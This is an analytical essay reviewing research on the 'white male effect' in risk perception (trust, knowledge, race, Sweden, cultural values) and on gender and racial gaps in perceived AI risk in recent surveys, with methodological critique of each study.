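Most people can't inspect a reactor, so they depend on the company that runs it and the officials who regulate it. White men may trust these institutions more and therefore see less danger. If so, differences in perceived risk should be smaller among people who trust the institutions equally, and largest for hazards that an institution manages.

Trust can't be the whole explanation. In the 1994 survey, white men's ratings were especially low for suntanning and stress as well as for nuclear power, although people don't rely on a company to manage the risk of suntanning. In a study by Rivers and colleagues, even African Americans who trusted experts did not see risks the way low-scoring white men did.

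Satterfield and colleagues note that Finucane's team also found white men's trust to be "qualified". White men accepted that institutions could impose small risks on people without their knowledge, but they were keener than others to manage risks themselves. This seems to reflect confidence in their own control as much as faith in experts, and it would fit the power explanation at least as well.

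The causation may also run the other way, with perceived risk affecting trust. Someone who already thinks a nuclear plant is harmless has little reason to suspect its managers of lying, while someone who thinks it is deadly may hear their reassurances as a cover-up. Values could also shape both perceived risk and trust, since people who are unsure about a danger tend to believe those who share their outlook.

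A one-time survey will find the same correlation in all of these cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need an event that damages trust without affecting the hazard. For example, a nuclear plant's finance director might turn out to be an embezzler, which has no bearing on the reactor's safety. If the same local residents rated the reactor as more dangerous afterwards, trust would be causing at least some of the change. If only their opinion of the company fell, perceived risk would not seem to depend much on trust.

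How trust affects perceived AI risk depends on what the trusted people claim. Nuclear companies told the public that their plants were safe, so people who believed them saw less risk, but people who believe an AI developer's warning will see more risk.

### Does knowing more make people less afraid?

Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* describes the "naive answer" that white men and scientists are coldly rational while everyone else is emotional and ignorant. This answer has some initial appeal because far more people fear nuclear power than coal, even though nuclear power has caused far fewer direct deaths. If white men had received more scientific training on average, they might be better informed.

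This explanation predicts that men and women with the same training will agree about risk. Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic (1997), in *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, tested this with a postal survey of scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, chosen at random from the American Association for the Advancement of Science's members in biology and the physical sciences. The men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than the women did. Neither differences in scientific training nor attitudes towards nature and technology explained the gap.

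Life scientists also saw more risk than physical scientists. The effects of gender and field were additive, so women in the physical sciences still rated nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues did. Simple ignorance therefore can't explain this gender gap, although men and women with equal training may have had different jobs, seniority or ties to the nuclear industry.

Greater knowledge could still lead people with different values to agree. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Participants also answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 mathematical word problems.

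Hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, while egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. The two groups were further apart among people with higher test scores, the opposite of what we would expect if the disagreement came from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability. Egalitarian communitarians with higher scores were slightly more worried (a correlation of 0.08), and hierarchical individualists with higher scores were slightly less worried (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power also widened with test scores.

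Kahan and his colleagues suggested that people who reason better are also better at finding evidence for what their group already believes. An ordinary person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but they may lose friends by disagreeing with them, so it makes sense for them to agree.

The correlations were tiny, though. Test scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in either group, and the groups differed by more than four points regardless of scores. The study is good evidence that scientific knowledge didn't bring the groups together, but weaker evidence that it drove them apart. The researchers also measured people only once, so they couldn't tell whether learning more science had changed anyone's mind.

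Better-educated people don't always perceive less risk either. In the 2004 survey, they saw more danger in guns and less in abortion. Any effect of knowledge presumably depends on what well-informed people believe about the particular hazard, and many AI researchers think AI is very dangerous.

### Biology and a general dislike of risk

Women might be more cautious than men by nature, or caring for children might make them more alert to harm. The main evidence against both explanations is the apparent lack of a gender gap among non-white Americans in the 1994 study.

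Biology could lower men's risk ratings in every group while discrimination raises the ratings of non-white people of both sexes. The common objection that non-white men are more worried than white men is therefore a weak one against the biological explanation. A missing gender gap among non-white people would be much harder to explain this way.

It has become less clear that the gender gap in perceived risk is missing among non-white people. Satterfield and colleagues surveyed more than twice as many non-white respondents as Flynn's team and found that non-white women rated 10 of 19 hazards significantly higher than non-white men did. Only 2 of these differences remained significant under a stricter test that limits false positives across many comparisons. The small non-white sample in Flynn's 1994 study may have hidden part of the gap.

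The gap between women and men also varied among non-white groups. Black women gave higher average ratings than Black men on 13 of the 19 hazards. Hispanic women also gave higher average ratings than Hispanic men on 13, but Asian women did so on only 5 compared with Asian men. In the 2004 survey, Black women and men were equally concerned about the environment, but Black women were more worried about guns. A fixed biological difference should produce a steadier pattern, although it could still contribute.

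People often confuse risk aversion with perceived risk. Risk aversion means disliking a gamble, and someone can refuse a gamble without overestimating the chance of losing. Women's general caution doesn't seem to explain the gender gap. In the 2004 survey, questions about thrill-seeking, a test of that caution, didn't help predict environmental concern (the coefficient was −0.03), and the gap remained among men and women with the same taste for thrills.

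The economist Julie Nelson has questioned whether women are more risk-averse than men. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, she reanalysed studies from several fields and found that the difference varied widely in size between settings and did not hold up when experimenters changed the social context. She also suspected that researchers and reviewers found female risk aversion partly because they expected it. White men's worries about business taxes also support her doubt, since men can look bold when a list of hazards leaves out what frightens them.

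### Predictions for AI

The people who ran the nuclear industry were largely the same people who trusted it and knew the most about the technology, so these explanations were hard to separate. They may be easier to separate for AI, because some of its best-informed critics expect a catastrophe, some of its developers warn about it, and it could threaten well-paid office jobs before it threatens cleaners and plumbers.

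| Explanation | Gender | Race in the United States | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and vulnerability | Women see more risk if they have less control over AI or more to lose from it. | Non-white people see more risk, but less so among people who feel equally vulnerable. | Poorer people see more risk, unless AI mainly threatens well-paid jobs. |
| Identity protection | Men see less risk mainly if they have hierarchical or individualist values and AI supports their standing. If AI threatens it, they see more. | White people see less risk under the same conditions. | Income has little effect among people with the same values. |
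| Trust | Women see more risk if they trust reassuring developers less. Equally trusting men and women agree. | Non-white people see more risk if they trust reassuring developers less. | Poorer people see more risk if they trust reassuring developers less. |
| Knowledge | Equally informed men and women agree. | Equally informed people agree, whatever their race. | Richer people see less risk only if they know more and knowing more is reassuring. |
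| Biology or general risk aversion | Women see more risk in every racial and income group. | No gap. | No gap. |

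## Where did the pattern fail before AI?

Most explanations for the white male effect imply that it has limits. If it comes from social advantage, other advantaged groups should show it too, and white men should stop showing it when a hazard threatens their own position. Before pollsters began asking about AI, researchers had looked for the effect in heavily polluted parts of the United States, among Asian Americans, in Sweden and across a wider range of hazards. They found it in the polluted areas, but the other results were mixed.

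### Living with the pollution

White men might see little danger in pollution because they live further away from it. Marshall (2004), in *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk*, looked for the white male effect among residents of "Cancer Alley", the industrial stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. Women there rated environmental risks as more serious than men did, and Black residents rated them as more serious than white residents did. These differences came mostly from white men, whose ratings were unusually low, and Black women, whose ratings were unusually high. Both groups still differed significantly from other residents after Marshall added controls. Marshall, Picou and colleagues (2006), in *Environmental Risk Perceptions And The White Male Effect*, studied the same question among coastal residents of the Deep South.

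The Louisiana result suggests that white men's low ratings don't depend on living somewhere clean. It is weaker evidence that white men are a special case, because separate gender and race gaps would also put white men and Black women at the extremes.

Cancer Alley is about 85 miles long, and some residents live much closer to the plants than others. Greenberg and Schneider found that men and women felt equally threatened in neighbourhoods with several hazards nearby. Both results could be right if the white men in Marshall's survey tended to live further from the plants.

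*Racial Differences in Perceptions of Air Pollution Health Risk* reports that Black and Hispanic residents of the Houston area perceived more risk from air pollution than white residents did. After the researchers controlled for exposure to industrial and traffic pollution and for other demographic traits, the difference between Hispanic and white residents was no longer significant. The difference between Black and white residents remained highly significant, so exposure and those traits did not fully explain it.

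### Asian men and the "non-white" category

Houston residents from other minority groups perceived less risk than Black and Hispanic residents did, a difference that a single "non-white" category would have hidden. Ratings also varied considerably among Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women in the national survey that Finucane and colleagues used. Slovic (2013) reports in *Sociopolitical Determinants of Perceived Risk, 1998*, the archive record of that survey, that Asian men gave six items lower risk ratings than white men did.

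When Satterfield and colleagues pooled the non-white respondents from the same interviews, white men gave the lowest ratings on 18 of 19 hazards. The exception was cars, which white and non-white men rated about the same. Pooling therefore made white men look more unusual than they were.

It's hard to tell how closely Asian men resembled white men, because the record doesn't specify whether Slovic counted every difference or only statistically significant ones. Asian men gave lower ratings than white men on six of the 40 items. If that count includes every difference, white men still usually gave the lower rating, since identical views would have put Asian men lower on about 20 items by chance. But if Slovic counted only significant differences, the six items are much stronger evidence that Asian men sometimes saw less risk.

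The sample also included only 101 Asian men and women. To find enough of them, the researchers called areas where more than 75% of residents were Asian and added households chosen by surname. In this extra sample, 32.6% of the people they tried to reach took part, compared with 46.8% in the survey as a whole. Asian Americans who lived in more mixed areas, or who declined to be interviewed, may have held different views.

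A 2003 study by Palmer, which compared white, African-American, Mexican-American and Taiwanese-American respondents, gives clearer evidence. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* notes that Taiwanese-American men, like white men, rated health and technology risks lower than white women, Taiwanese-American women, African Americans and Mexican Americans did. Both groups of men also favoured individualist over egalitarian values, while African Americans, who rated the risks high, were more likely to be egalitarian. Palmer suggested calling the pattern a "low risk effect" instead of a white male effect.

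The low ratings from Taiwanese-American men are hard to explain by the idea that white men see less danger because they run the industries that create it, since Taiwanese-American men mostly don't run them. Taiwanese Americans are advantaged in some ways, with high average incomes and levels of education. But household income can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwanese-American women often live in the same households as these men and still gave higher ratings. Shared values fit the results better, although the study doesn't show that those values caused the low ratings.

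Palmer found no such pattern for financial activities. If feeling vulnerable made people see more risk in everything, we might expect a gap there too, because poorer families are less able to absorb a loss.

These studies are a reason to be careful with polls that report a single "non-white" figure for AI, since that figure may average Asian Americans with people who answer quite differently.

### Trust in managers but not in government

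The second American survey also complicates the claim that white men trust institutions more. According to Slovic, white men trusted technology managers more than other respondents did but trusted the government less. The 1994 study couldn't have detected this difference because its question combined government and industry.

Satterfield and colleagues repeated the 1994 exercise of removing the lowest-scoring white men. The low-scoring subgroup contained 48% of white men, a larger share than in the first survey. These men were more likely than other respondents to disagree that people in authority tend to abuse their power (30.2% versus 18.4%). However, about seven in ten of them did not disagree, so describing them as generally trusting of authority would overstate the result.

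So the older research doesn't support a single prediction about "institutional trust" in AI. White men could trust AI developers more than other people do, but trust the officials who regulate those developers less.

### Did the gender gap disappear in Sweden?

Nils-Eric Sahlin, a philosopher at Lund University, told Science News that if the social explanations are right, the white male effect isn't permanent. In a hundred years another group might have the most control over society's hazards and see the least risk in them. Comparing countries is a quicker way to investigate this, because women are more equal in some than in others.

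In 2011, Olofsson and Rashid published a test of the white male effect in Sweden, using a national survey of 1,472 people from the winter of 2005. Men and women did not differ significantly in perceived risk, but people with foreign backgrounds perceived more risk than native Swedes. Olofsson and Rashid attributed the missing gender gap to relative equality between the sexes, and the gap by background to inequality and discrimination. They proposed the name "societal inequality effect".

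A missing gender gap would be strong evidence against a fixed biological difference. Margo Wilson, who defended biological explanations, argued in Science News that researchers should compare men and women within culturally similar groups. She noted that women in Chicago kill other women at a higher rate than men in England kill other men, even though men are more violent than women within each culture she and Martin Daly had studied. Comparing Swedish men with Swedish women is much closer to what she wanted than comparing white men with Black women in the United States.

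However, the result depends on which hazards the survey covered. Rasmussen, Ewald and Sterner (2020) note in *Gender and life-stage dependent reactions to the risk of radioactive contamination* that Olofsson and Rashid found the smallest gender difference for technological systems but didn't ask about nuclear accidents or radiation. Gender gaps elsewhere had been particularly large for those hazards.

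Rasmussen and colleagues surveyed 2,291 Swedes in February and March 2019, about half from a national sample and the rest from three areas with nuclear plants. They asked people to imagine that a nuclear accident had contaminated their neighbourhood and that the authorities had cleaned it up. Women were more likely than men to say they would be very worried and to prefer moving away. Parents with children at home and younger people were also more worried.

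This shows that Swedish women don't always respond to hazards as Swedish men do, but the answers don't measure perceived risk alone. The question about worry included a statement that measurements showed the radiation to be harmless, and the question about moving included a statement that the authorities had declared the respondent's home safe. A woman who said she would leave might have been more afraid of radiation or less willing to believe the authorities. The same ambiguity arises when a pollster describes an AI system as "tested and safe" and then asks how worried people are.

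Women's greater worry may also be partly justified. Rasmussen and his colleagues cite estimates that, after exposure to the same fallout, a 30-year-old woman has about 1.2 times a man's added lifetime risk of cancer. A newborn girl's added risk is about 4.5 times that of the 30-year-old woman.

In two Swedish national surveys from 2005 to 2008, Olofsson and Öhman (2015, *Vulnerability, values and heterogeneity*) found that men rated "known" and "dread" risks lower than women did, but rated "controlled" risks higher. Averaging the ratings for all three kinds could cancel out these differences and show no gender gap. Olofsson and Öhman still concluded that gender mattered less in Sweden than in the American studies, which seems safer than concluding that it didn't matter.

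Swedish men and women differ only slightly on climate change. *Gender differences in climate change denial in Sweden* reports that 3% of men and 1% of women think it entirely false that human activity is the main cause. Men are three times as likely to hold this view, but the gap is 2 percentage points.

Even if the gender gap is smaller in Sweden, one country isn't enough to show that equality is the reason. Sweden also differs from the United States in its health care, welfare system and politics, any of which might make men and women feel similarly safe. A better test would be to ask people in many countries the same questions and check whether the gender gap is smaller where equality is greater.

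The gap by foreign background also has more than one possible explanation. Discrimination might make people feel vulnerable, as Olofsson and Rashid argued, but immigrants may also have lived through wars or industrial accidents elsewhere. "Foreign background" is as broad a category as "non-white". The largest foreign-born group in Sweden in 2005 came from Finland, and their experience of Sweden presumably differed from that of Iraqi refugees.

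### Hazards that worry white men more

Climate change fits the American pattern well. McCright and Dunlap had noticed that prominent people who denied it were overwhelmingly conservative white men. To see whether the same was true of the public, they analysed ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 for *Cool Dudes* (2011), and conservative white men again stood out for denial, Scientific American reports. McCright and Dunlap's later work on a wide range of environmental problems also found that the effect of conservatism depended on race and gender.

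Denial isn't quite the same as low perceived risk, since someone who thinks climate change is natural could still fear floods. But the Cultural Cognition Project found a similar pattern in 2012 when it asked people directly about the risk. White men gave lower ratings in a model that included only gender and race. When Kahan added cultural values and their interactions with gender and race, white men with hierarchical and individualist values accounted for the difference, and ratings varied little by gender or race among everyone else.

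For the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan tested whether white hierarchical individualist men are hard to frighten in general. If they were, they should have given low risk ratings to almost everything. He used a nationally representative survey from April and May 2013 to compare these men, about a sixth of the population, with everyone else.

| Possible danger | White hierarchical individualist men, compared with everyone else |
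|---|---|
| Climate change | Saw less risk |
| Guns | Saw less risk |
| Restrictions on handguns | Saw more risk |
| Environmental and other government regulation | Saw more risk |
| Decriminalising marijuana | Saw more risk |
| Privately owned drones | Saw more risk |
| Genetically modified food | Saw similarly high risk |
| Childhood vaccines | Saw similarly low risk |

Identity-protective cognition predicts some of these reversals, since men who gain status from business and guns have a motive to see danger in restricting either. Kahan also expected these men to worry about private activities that threatened their identity, but he didn't predict which ones. He explained their fear of drones only after seeing the data, so that fear is much weaker evidence for the theory.

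The comparison also can't separate the effect of being a white man from the effect of his values. Women with the same values may be just as worried about regulation. And as with business taxes, some respondents may only have meant that regulation is bad for the economy.

The early surveys, by contrast, listed many industrial hazards, and people who expect to gain from an industry have more reason to tolerate its dangers. In the survey that Satterfield and colleagues used, 69.1% of the low-scoring white men thought the economic benefits of local industries outweighed the risks, compared with 55.9% of everyone else. These men could likewise appear relaxed in a poll about the dangers of AI but worried in one about the dangers of *regulating* AI.

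Genetically modified food is a useful comparison for AI because it is also a new technology that private companies sell to the public. Both groups in Kahan's survey rated it as riskier than climate change, and only terrorism scored higher. Kahan had also found no cultural divide over it in earlier surveys, but the high ratings surprised him. So white hierarchical individualist men don't always dismiss the risks of a commercial technology that other people consider very risky.

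## Do women see more risk in AI than men?

Surveys consistently find that women are more negative about AI than men. But most of these surveys ask whether AI will do more harm than good, and a woman who expects few benefits can give the same answer as one who fears a disaster. When researchers ask about the dangers alone, the results are mixed.

### Pew's February 2026 survey

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's survey of 5,119 adults, the best recent source on how American opinions differ between groups. The survey ran from 17 to 23 February 2026 and drew on a standing panel, which Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Respondents included 2,397 men and 2,664 women; 3,117 were white, 683 Hispanic, 554 Asian and 505 Black. Pew surveyed extra Asian adults to measure their views more precisely, then weighted the results to match the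 population.

Pew got responses from 87% of the panel members it approached. But most people turn down the original invitation to join the panel and others drop out later, so the overall response rate was only 3%. Weighting can correct for differences in age, education and how often people use the internet, but not for a dislike of surveys or technology that those traits don't capture.

Park reports the results by gender. The last column of the table is calculated from the same figures and leaves out everyone who answered "not sure".

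| | Men | Women | Gap (points) | Gap without "not sure" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a negative effect on society | 36% | 43% | 7 | 10 |
| Expect a positive effect on society | 22% | 11% | 11 | 12 |
| Expect a negative effect on themselves | 27% | 33% | 6 | 10 |
| Expect a positive effect on themselves | 29% | 17% | 12 | 13 |
| Think AI is advancing too quickly | 58% | 68% | 10 | 13 |

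The margin of error for a difference between men and women is about 3 points, so none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. They all grow when unsure people are left out, because more women than men were unsure.

Men were twice as likely as women to expect AI to be good for society, but more men still expected harm than benefit. Men were about evenly split on how AI would affect their own lives, while women were about twice as likely to expect a negative effect as a positive one.

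None of these questions measures only perceived risk. For example, someone could think AI is moving too fast just because they find it tiresome. The gender figures also combine all racial groups, so they can't show whether white men answer differently from everyone else.

### Are women warier because they use AI less?

In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women told Pew they had used a chatbot, so lack of experience might have explained some of women's scepticism. By February 2026, when Pew asked a slightly different question, the figures were 50% for men and 47% for women. Women were 7 points more likely than men to expect AI to harm society, and the difference in use could explain only 3 of those points even if every non-user expected harm and no user did.

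*Women are avoiding the very technology that threatens them most* (Munis, 2026) repeats a common estimate that women use AI at a 25% lower rate than men. But it also reports that, according to OpenAI, the share of ChatGPT users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025.

The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) combines a survey of more than 5,000 American adults with separate records of desktop web browsing. Women in the survey were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, but the browsing records showed no statistically significant difference. Some of the gap in surveys may therefore come from how men and women describe their use.

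Men seem to use AI more heavily. In Pew's survey, 27% of men and 20% of women used chatbots every day. In the Shorenstein Center's browsing data, among people who used AI, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on it and women spent 2.9%. Heavy use might make people more relaxed about AI, but people who are more relaxed about it might also use it more.

Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, argue that concern about AI's effects on society helps to explain why women use generative AI less than men. They analysed 9,172 responses to a British government survey from 2023 and 2024, in which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. As part of their evidence, they report that this gap was much wider among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health.

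The detailed figures for 2024 don't support that interpretation very well.

| Used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes, 2024 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14.7% | 20.4% |
| People who named mental health as a risk of AI | 13.9% | 33.4% |
| People who named data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| People who named job losses | 11.9% | 18.7% |
| People who named effects on the climate | 18.7% | 27.8% |

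Women who worried about mental health used AI about as much as women in general, but men with the same worry used it far more than men in general, which made the gap between the two groups wide. These men may have been younger, or using AI may have made them worried. Women who worried about privacy or jobs used AI somewhat less, as Stephany and Duszynski's argument would predict, but women who worried about the climate used it more.

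The researchers also trained statistical models to predict who used AI frequently. An index of these four worries contributed more to the predictions for women than for men, especially among young adults. This doesn't show that the worries put women off AI, because a worry can also help predict use if it is more common among frequent users. The models were fairly weak, scoring between 0.61 and 0.70 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

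In a third analysis, Stephany and Duszynski matched people aged 18 to 35 from the 2023 survey with similar people from the 2024 survey. When the woman from 2024 was more optimistic than her match about AI's effect on society, she also used AI more in 34% of pairs, compared with 14% of the other pairs. For men, the figures were 38% and 22%. Only the difference for women was statistically significant, but differences of 20 and 16 points are too similar to show that optimism matters more to women. They acknowledge that none of their results show causation.

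### A gamble and a guarantee

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues proposed in *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence* that women are more sceptical of AI than men because they are more averse to risk and more exposed to harm from AI. This was a conference paper, and the finished study appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026.

The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* reports the main results of a November 2023 survey of 3,049 Americans and Canadians. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for them and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. The respondents came from a YouGov panel that people can choose to join, so they represent the two countries less reliably than Pew's panel represents the United States.

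The women's average was 11% higher than the men's, a gap of half a point on a ten-point scale. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes this as women being about 11% *more likely* to think the risks outweigh the benefits, which is a different claim. Both averages were slightly below the midpoint, so on average neither group agreed that the risks were greater.

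To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers asked people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of winning $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so choosing the guarantee shows some dislike of risk. More women than men chose the guarantee. Men and women who chose the gamble rated AI similarly, and a clear gender gap appeared only among people who chose the guarantee.

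If a greater dislike of risk fully explained the gap, cautious men and women should also have agreed. But this question doesn't separate slightly cautious people from extremely cautious ones, so the women who chose the guarantee may have been more cautious on average than the men who did.

The 0-to-10 ratings also mix perceived risk with risk aversion. If a woman dislikes taking risks more than a man does, she may say the risks of AI outweigh the benefits while he says the opposite, even if they agree about how dangerous AI is.

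The researchers then ran an experiment in which respondents read about a company considering generative AI and the chance that this would create more jobs than it destroyed. The chance ranged from 100% down to 30%. When job gains were certain, men and women supported the company's plan about equally. At 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98.

When job gains are guaranteed, people don't have to guess how AI will affect jobs or decide whether the risk is worth taking. If women simply disliked AI or the companies that adopt it, they should have been less supportive even when the job gains were certain. Everyone in the 30% group read the same odds, so the gap there probably came from how men and women reacted to those odds, unless women were less inclined to believe them.

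Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". The experiment doesn't quite show this, because a 30% chance of job gains is bad as well as uncertain, and the outcome is less uncertain at 30% than at 50%. Women may have reacted more strongly to the likely job losses than to the uncertainty.

Telling respondents that there was no chance of job gains would have helped separate these explanations. The outcome would have been certain again, so the gap should have closed if women were reacting only to uncertainty. If they were reacting to job losses, the gap should have been at least as wide as at 30%.

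Women's views on regulation fit the second explanation slightly better. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*, women's support for government intervention rose as job losses became more likely, while men's barely changed.

The gap may also have little to do with AI in particular. Women may be warier of any economic change that could cost people their jobs. The gap was about the same size as the gender gap in attitudes to international trade, which the researchers used as a benchmark. An earlier survey of ten advanced economies by some of the same researchers also found a significant gender gap in attitudes to automation and AI at work, according to the University of Oxford.

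### Do women have more to lose?

Differences in how much AI threatens men's and women's jobs don't seem to explain the whole gap. Borwein told Fortune that women saw AI as riskier than men did, both in jobs likely to benefit from AI and in jobs at risk of automation.

The study's main measure of exposure was crude, because it treated people without a university education as more exposed. ScienceBlog reports that women still saw more risk than men with the same education. The researchers also examined exposure by occupation, but people in the same occupation may face different risks if, for example, one is easier to replace.

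Some women have a lot to lose from AI. Munis cites a Brookings analysis of the 6.1 million American workers whose jobs AI is most likely to disrupt and who are least able to adapt. About 5.2 million of them (86%) are women, many in clerical and administrative jobs. These women are a small share of all working women in the United States, so they can't account for much of the national gender gap on their own, but other women could worry about these jobs on behalf of friends and relatives.

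Women might also benefit less from AI, even in the same job. Employed women in the Shorenstein Center's survey were less likely than employed men to report having training in AI, mentorship or encouragement to use it. Munis also describes a *Harvard Business Review* study in which people judged female engineers as less competent than male engineers for identical AI-assisted work. A woman who expects colleagues to think less of her for using AI has good reason to rate its benefits lower, regardless of how dangerous she thinks it is.

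In Pew's survey, 35% of men and 25% of women said chatbots helped their productivity, one of the larger gender differences in what people said they got from chatbots. The gap could reflect real differences in usefulness. Men's heavier use, or a tendency among men to give AI more credit for the same help, may explain some of it.

### More danger or fewer benefits?

The British survey recorded which of 11 risks people associated with AI. In 2024, women named five of them more often than men did, including the erosion of creativity (34% versus 27%) and terrorism (21% versus 18%). Men named the other six more often, including bias (15% versus 12%) and data privacy (26% versus 23%). These percentages are calculated from the counts in Stephany and Duszynski's appendix.

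Women and men differed more clearly in optimism, with about 35% of women and 44% of men optimistic about AI. Both named about 2.4 risks on average, possibly because the survey limited how many they could choose. Such a limit would hide any tendency among women to see more risks overall. Naming a risk also doesn't show how serious someone thinks it is.

The American and Canadian respondents gave similar answers when the researchers asked an open question about AI's benefits. According to Northeastern Global News, women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits were. They were also 2 to 3 points more likely to say they weren't sure or that there were none.

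Studies that measure perceived risk more directly have produced mixed results. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2021, found that men saw significantly less risk than women in AI in general, in driverless cars, and in medical diagnosis by AI. The study predates ChatGPT, so its respondents probably had different systems in mind than people do now. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, gender did not predict perceived risk.

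Whether women or men seem more fearful can also depend on which fear is measured. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compared 1,151 men and women on nine scales. Women scored higher on fear of a machine revolt (3.10 versus 2.95) and on "technoparanoia" (3.49 versus 3.27), but men scored higher on anxiety about AI replacing workers (2.95 versus 2.83) and about interacting with AI (2.91 versus 2.70). All these differences were small. The result for jobs is surprising if women are sceptical of AI mainly because they fear losing their own jobs.

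Other studies combine different fears or measure emotions more generally. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* (Russo et al., 2025) found that women were more anxious about AI, used it less and were less confident in their knowledge of it. In the Shorenstein Center's survey, women trusted AI less than men did and were more likely to associate it with concern, worry and anxiety, while men were more likely to associate it with curiosity, optimism and excitement.

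Such feelings are related to perceived risk but don't measure it. Two people who think AI is equally dangerous may feel differently about it because one works for a company that is about to adopt it. Someone can also be curious about AI *because* they think it is dangerous, as many safety researchers are.

### Does knowing more about AI close the gap?

Men are more likely than women to say they have heard a lot about AI (55% versus 41% in Pew's survey). This difference can explain little of the gender gap in perceived risk, because people who had heard a lot were almost as likely to expect a negative effect on society as those who had heard a little (39% versus 41%).

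The difference was larger for optimism. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 20% expected a positive effect, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little. If women had heard as much as men, and if hearing more made them correspondingly more optimistic, the 11-point gap in optimism would shrink by only about 1 point. People who have heard a lot about AI may still not understand it, since some of what they heard could be wrong.

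Park notes that Pew's survey of AI experts, published in 2025, also found women more negative about AI than men. Almost all AI experts know far more about the technology than the public does, so this finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that women are more negative only because they know less. Similarly, female scientists saw more risk in nuclear power than their male colleagues did.

Expertise might still narrow the gap without closing it. Male and female experts may also do different work, which could explain some of their disagreement. For example, more of the women might study bias, while more of the men might build models.

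A study of students seems to point the other way. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) surveyed 71 women and 68 men, most of them studying computer science or data science at one American university. The students rated their concern about 12 risks, such as job losses and autonomous weapons. They then read descriptions of 10 uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, and rated how risky each one was and how willing they would be to adopt it.

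The men were slightly more concerned about nine of the 12 named risks, and the women on average rated the ten uses of AI as slightly riskier. Neither overall difference was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that technical education leads men and women to perceive AI's risks in much the same way.

A sample of 139 people is too small to support that conclusion. In Pew's survey, the 7-point gap in negative expectations equals about 0.2 standard deviations, if opinions follow a bell curve. A study of this size would detect such a gap only about a fifth of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 800 students.

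The study can rule out very large differences. For the named risks, women's ratings could be from 0.20 standard deviations above men's to 0.47 below. For the ten uses of AI, the range is from 0.39 above to 0.28 below. So women in this group probably didn't see much more risk than men, but the study could easily have missed a gap as large as the one in the general public.

Yu and colleagues surveyed each student only once, so they couldn't measure the effect of education or tell whether men and women had disagreed before their courses began. Women who chose to study computing may already have been unusually comfortable with AI.

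The men were about 0.34 standard deviations more willing to adopt the ten systems, a difference that was barely statistically significant. If the difference is real, men and women who saw similar risks still differed in how willing they were to accept them. That would match the *PNAS Nexus* experiment, in which men and women read the same odds but reacted differently.

### How large is the gap, and what explains it?

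American men and women differ modestly in their overall expectations of AI, and gender is a poor predictor of whether a person expects it to do harm. Most women in Pew's survey did not expect AI to have a mainly negative effect on society, and majorities of both sexes thought it was advancing too quickly.

The gap also looks smaller for AI than for older hazards. In the survey that Satterfield and colleagues used, women's average ratings of 19 hazards were more than half a standard deviation above men's, compared with about 0.2 standard deviations for negative expectations of AI. Some of that difference arises because averaging many ratings removes random variation, which makes the gap between groups look larger relative to the spread of answers. For a fairer comparison, the same people would rate AI, nuclear waste and the other older hazards on the same scale.

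Inexperience and lack of knowledge are the weakest explanations for the gender gap, since women now use chatbots almost as much as men and the gap exists even among experts. Exposure to job losses may contribute, but it doesn't explain why women in jobs that AI could improve are also warier.

The *PNAS Nexus* experiment provides the best evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers controlled the odds shown to participants. It shows that women's support for AI depends more than men's on how likely a good outcome is. Either a general dislike of risk or greater concern for people who lose their jobs could produce this result, which isn't evidence for biology in particular. Magistro herself attributes the gap partly to women's exclusion from technical fields and to how parents and schools raise boys and girls.

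The power explanation is more convincing if it covers who benefits from AI as well as who is in danger. Women report less help from chatbots and less support for using them at work than men do, and they are less likely to expect any benefit from AI. These differences fit the idea that people accept a risk more easily when they expect to gain from it. But people who already dislike AI may also notice fewer benefits and turn down training, so causation could run both ways.

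Identity protection remains largely untested as an explanation for the gender gap in attitudes to AI. In Kahan's 2004 survey, the gender gap in environmental concern was wider among people with hierarchical values. Testing whether the same is true of AI would require measuring those values and perceived AI risk in the same people, but most surveys that found a gender gap in attitudes to AI reported neither.

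## Do racial minorities and other disadvantaged groups see more risk in AI?

In the best recent survey, white adults were the racial group most likely to expect AI to harm society, and two other studies found that Black Americans viewed AI more favourably than white Americans did. Research on the white male effect would lead us to expect the opposite, with white Americans less worried about AI than Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans. However, transgender, nonbinary and disabled people are more negative about AI than other Americans. Being disadvantaged doesn't seem to affect people's views of AI in one consistent direction.

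### Pew's results by race

Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026) reports by race what effect respondents to the February survey expected AI to have on society over the next 20 years.

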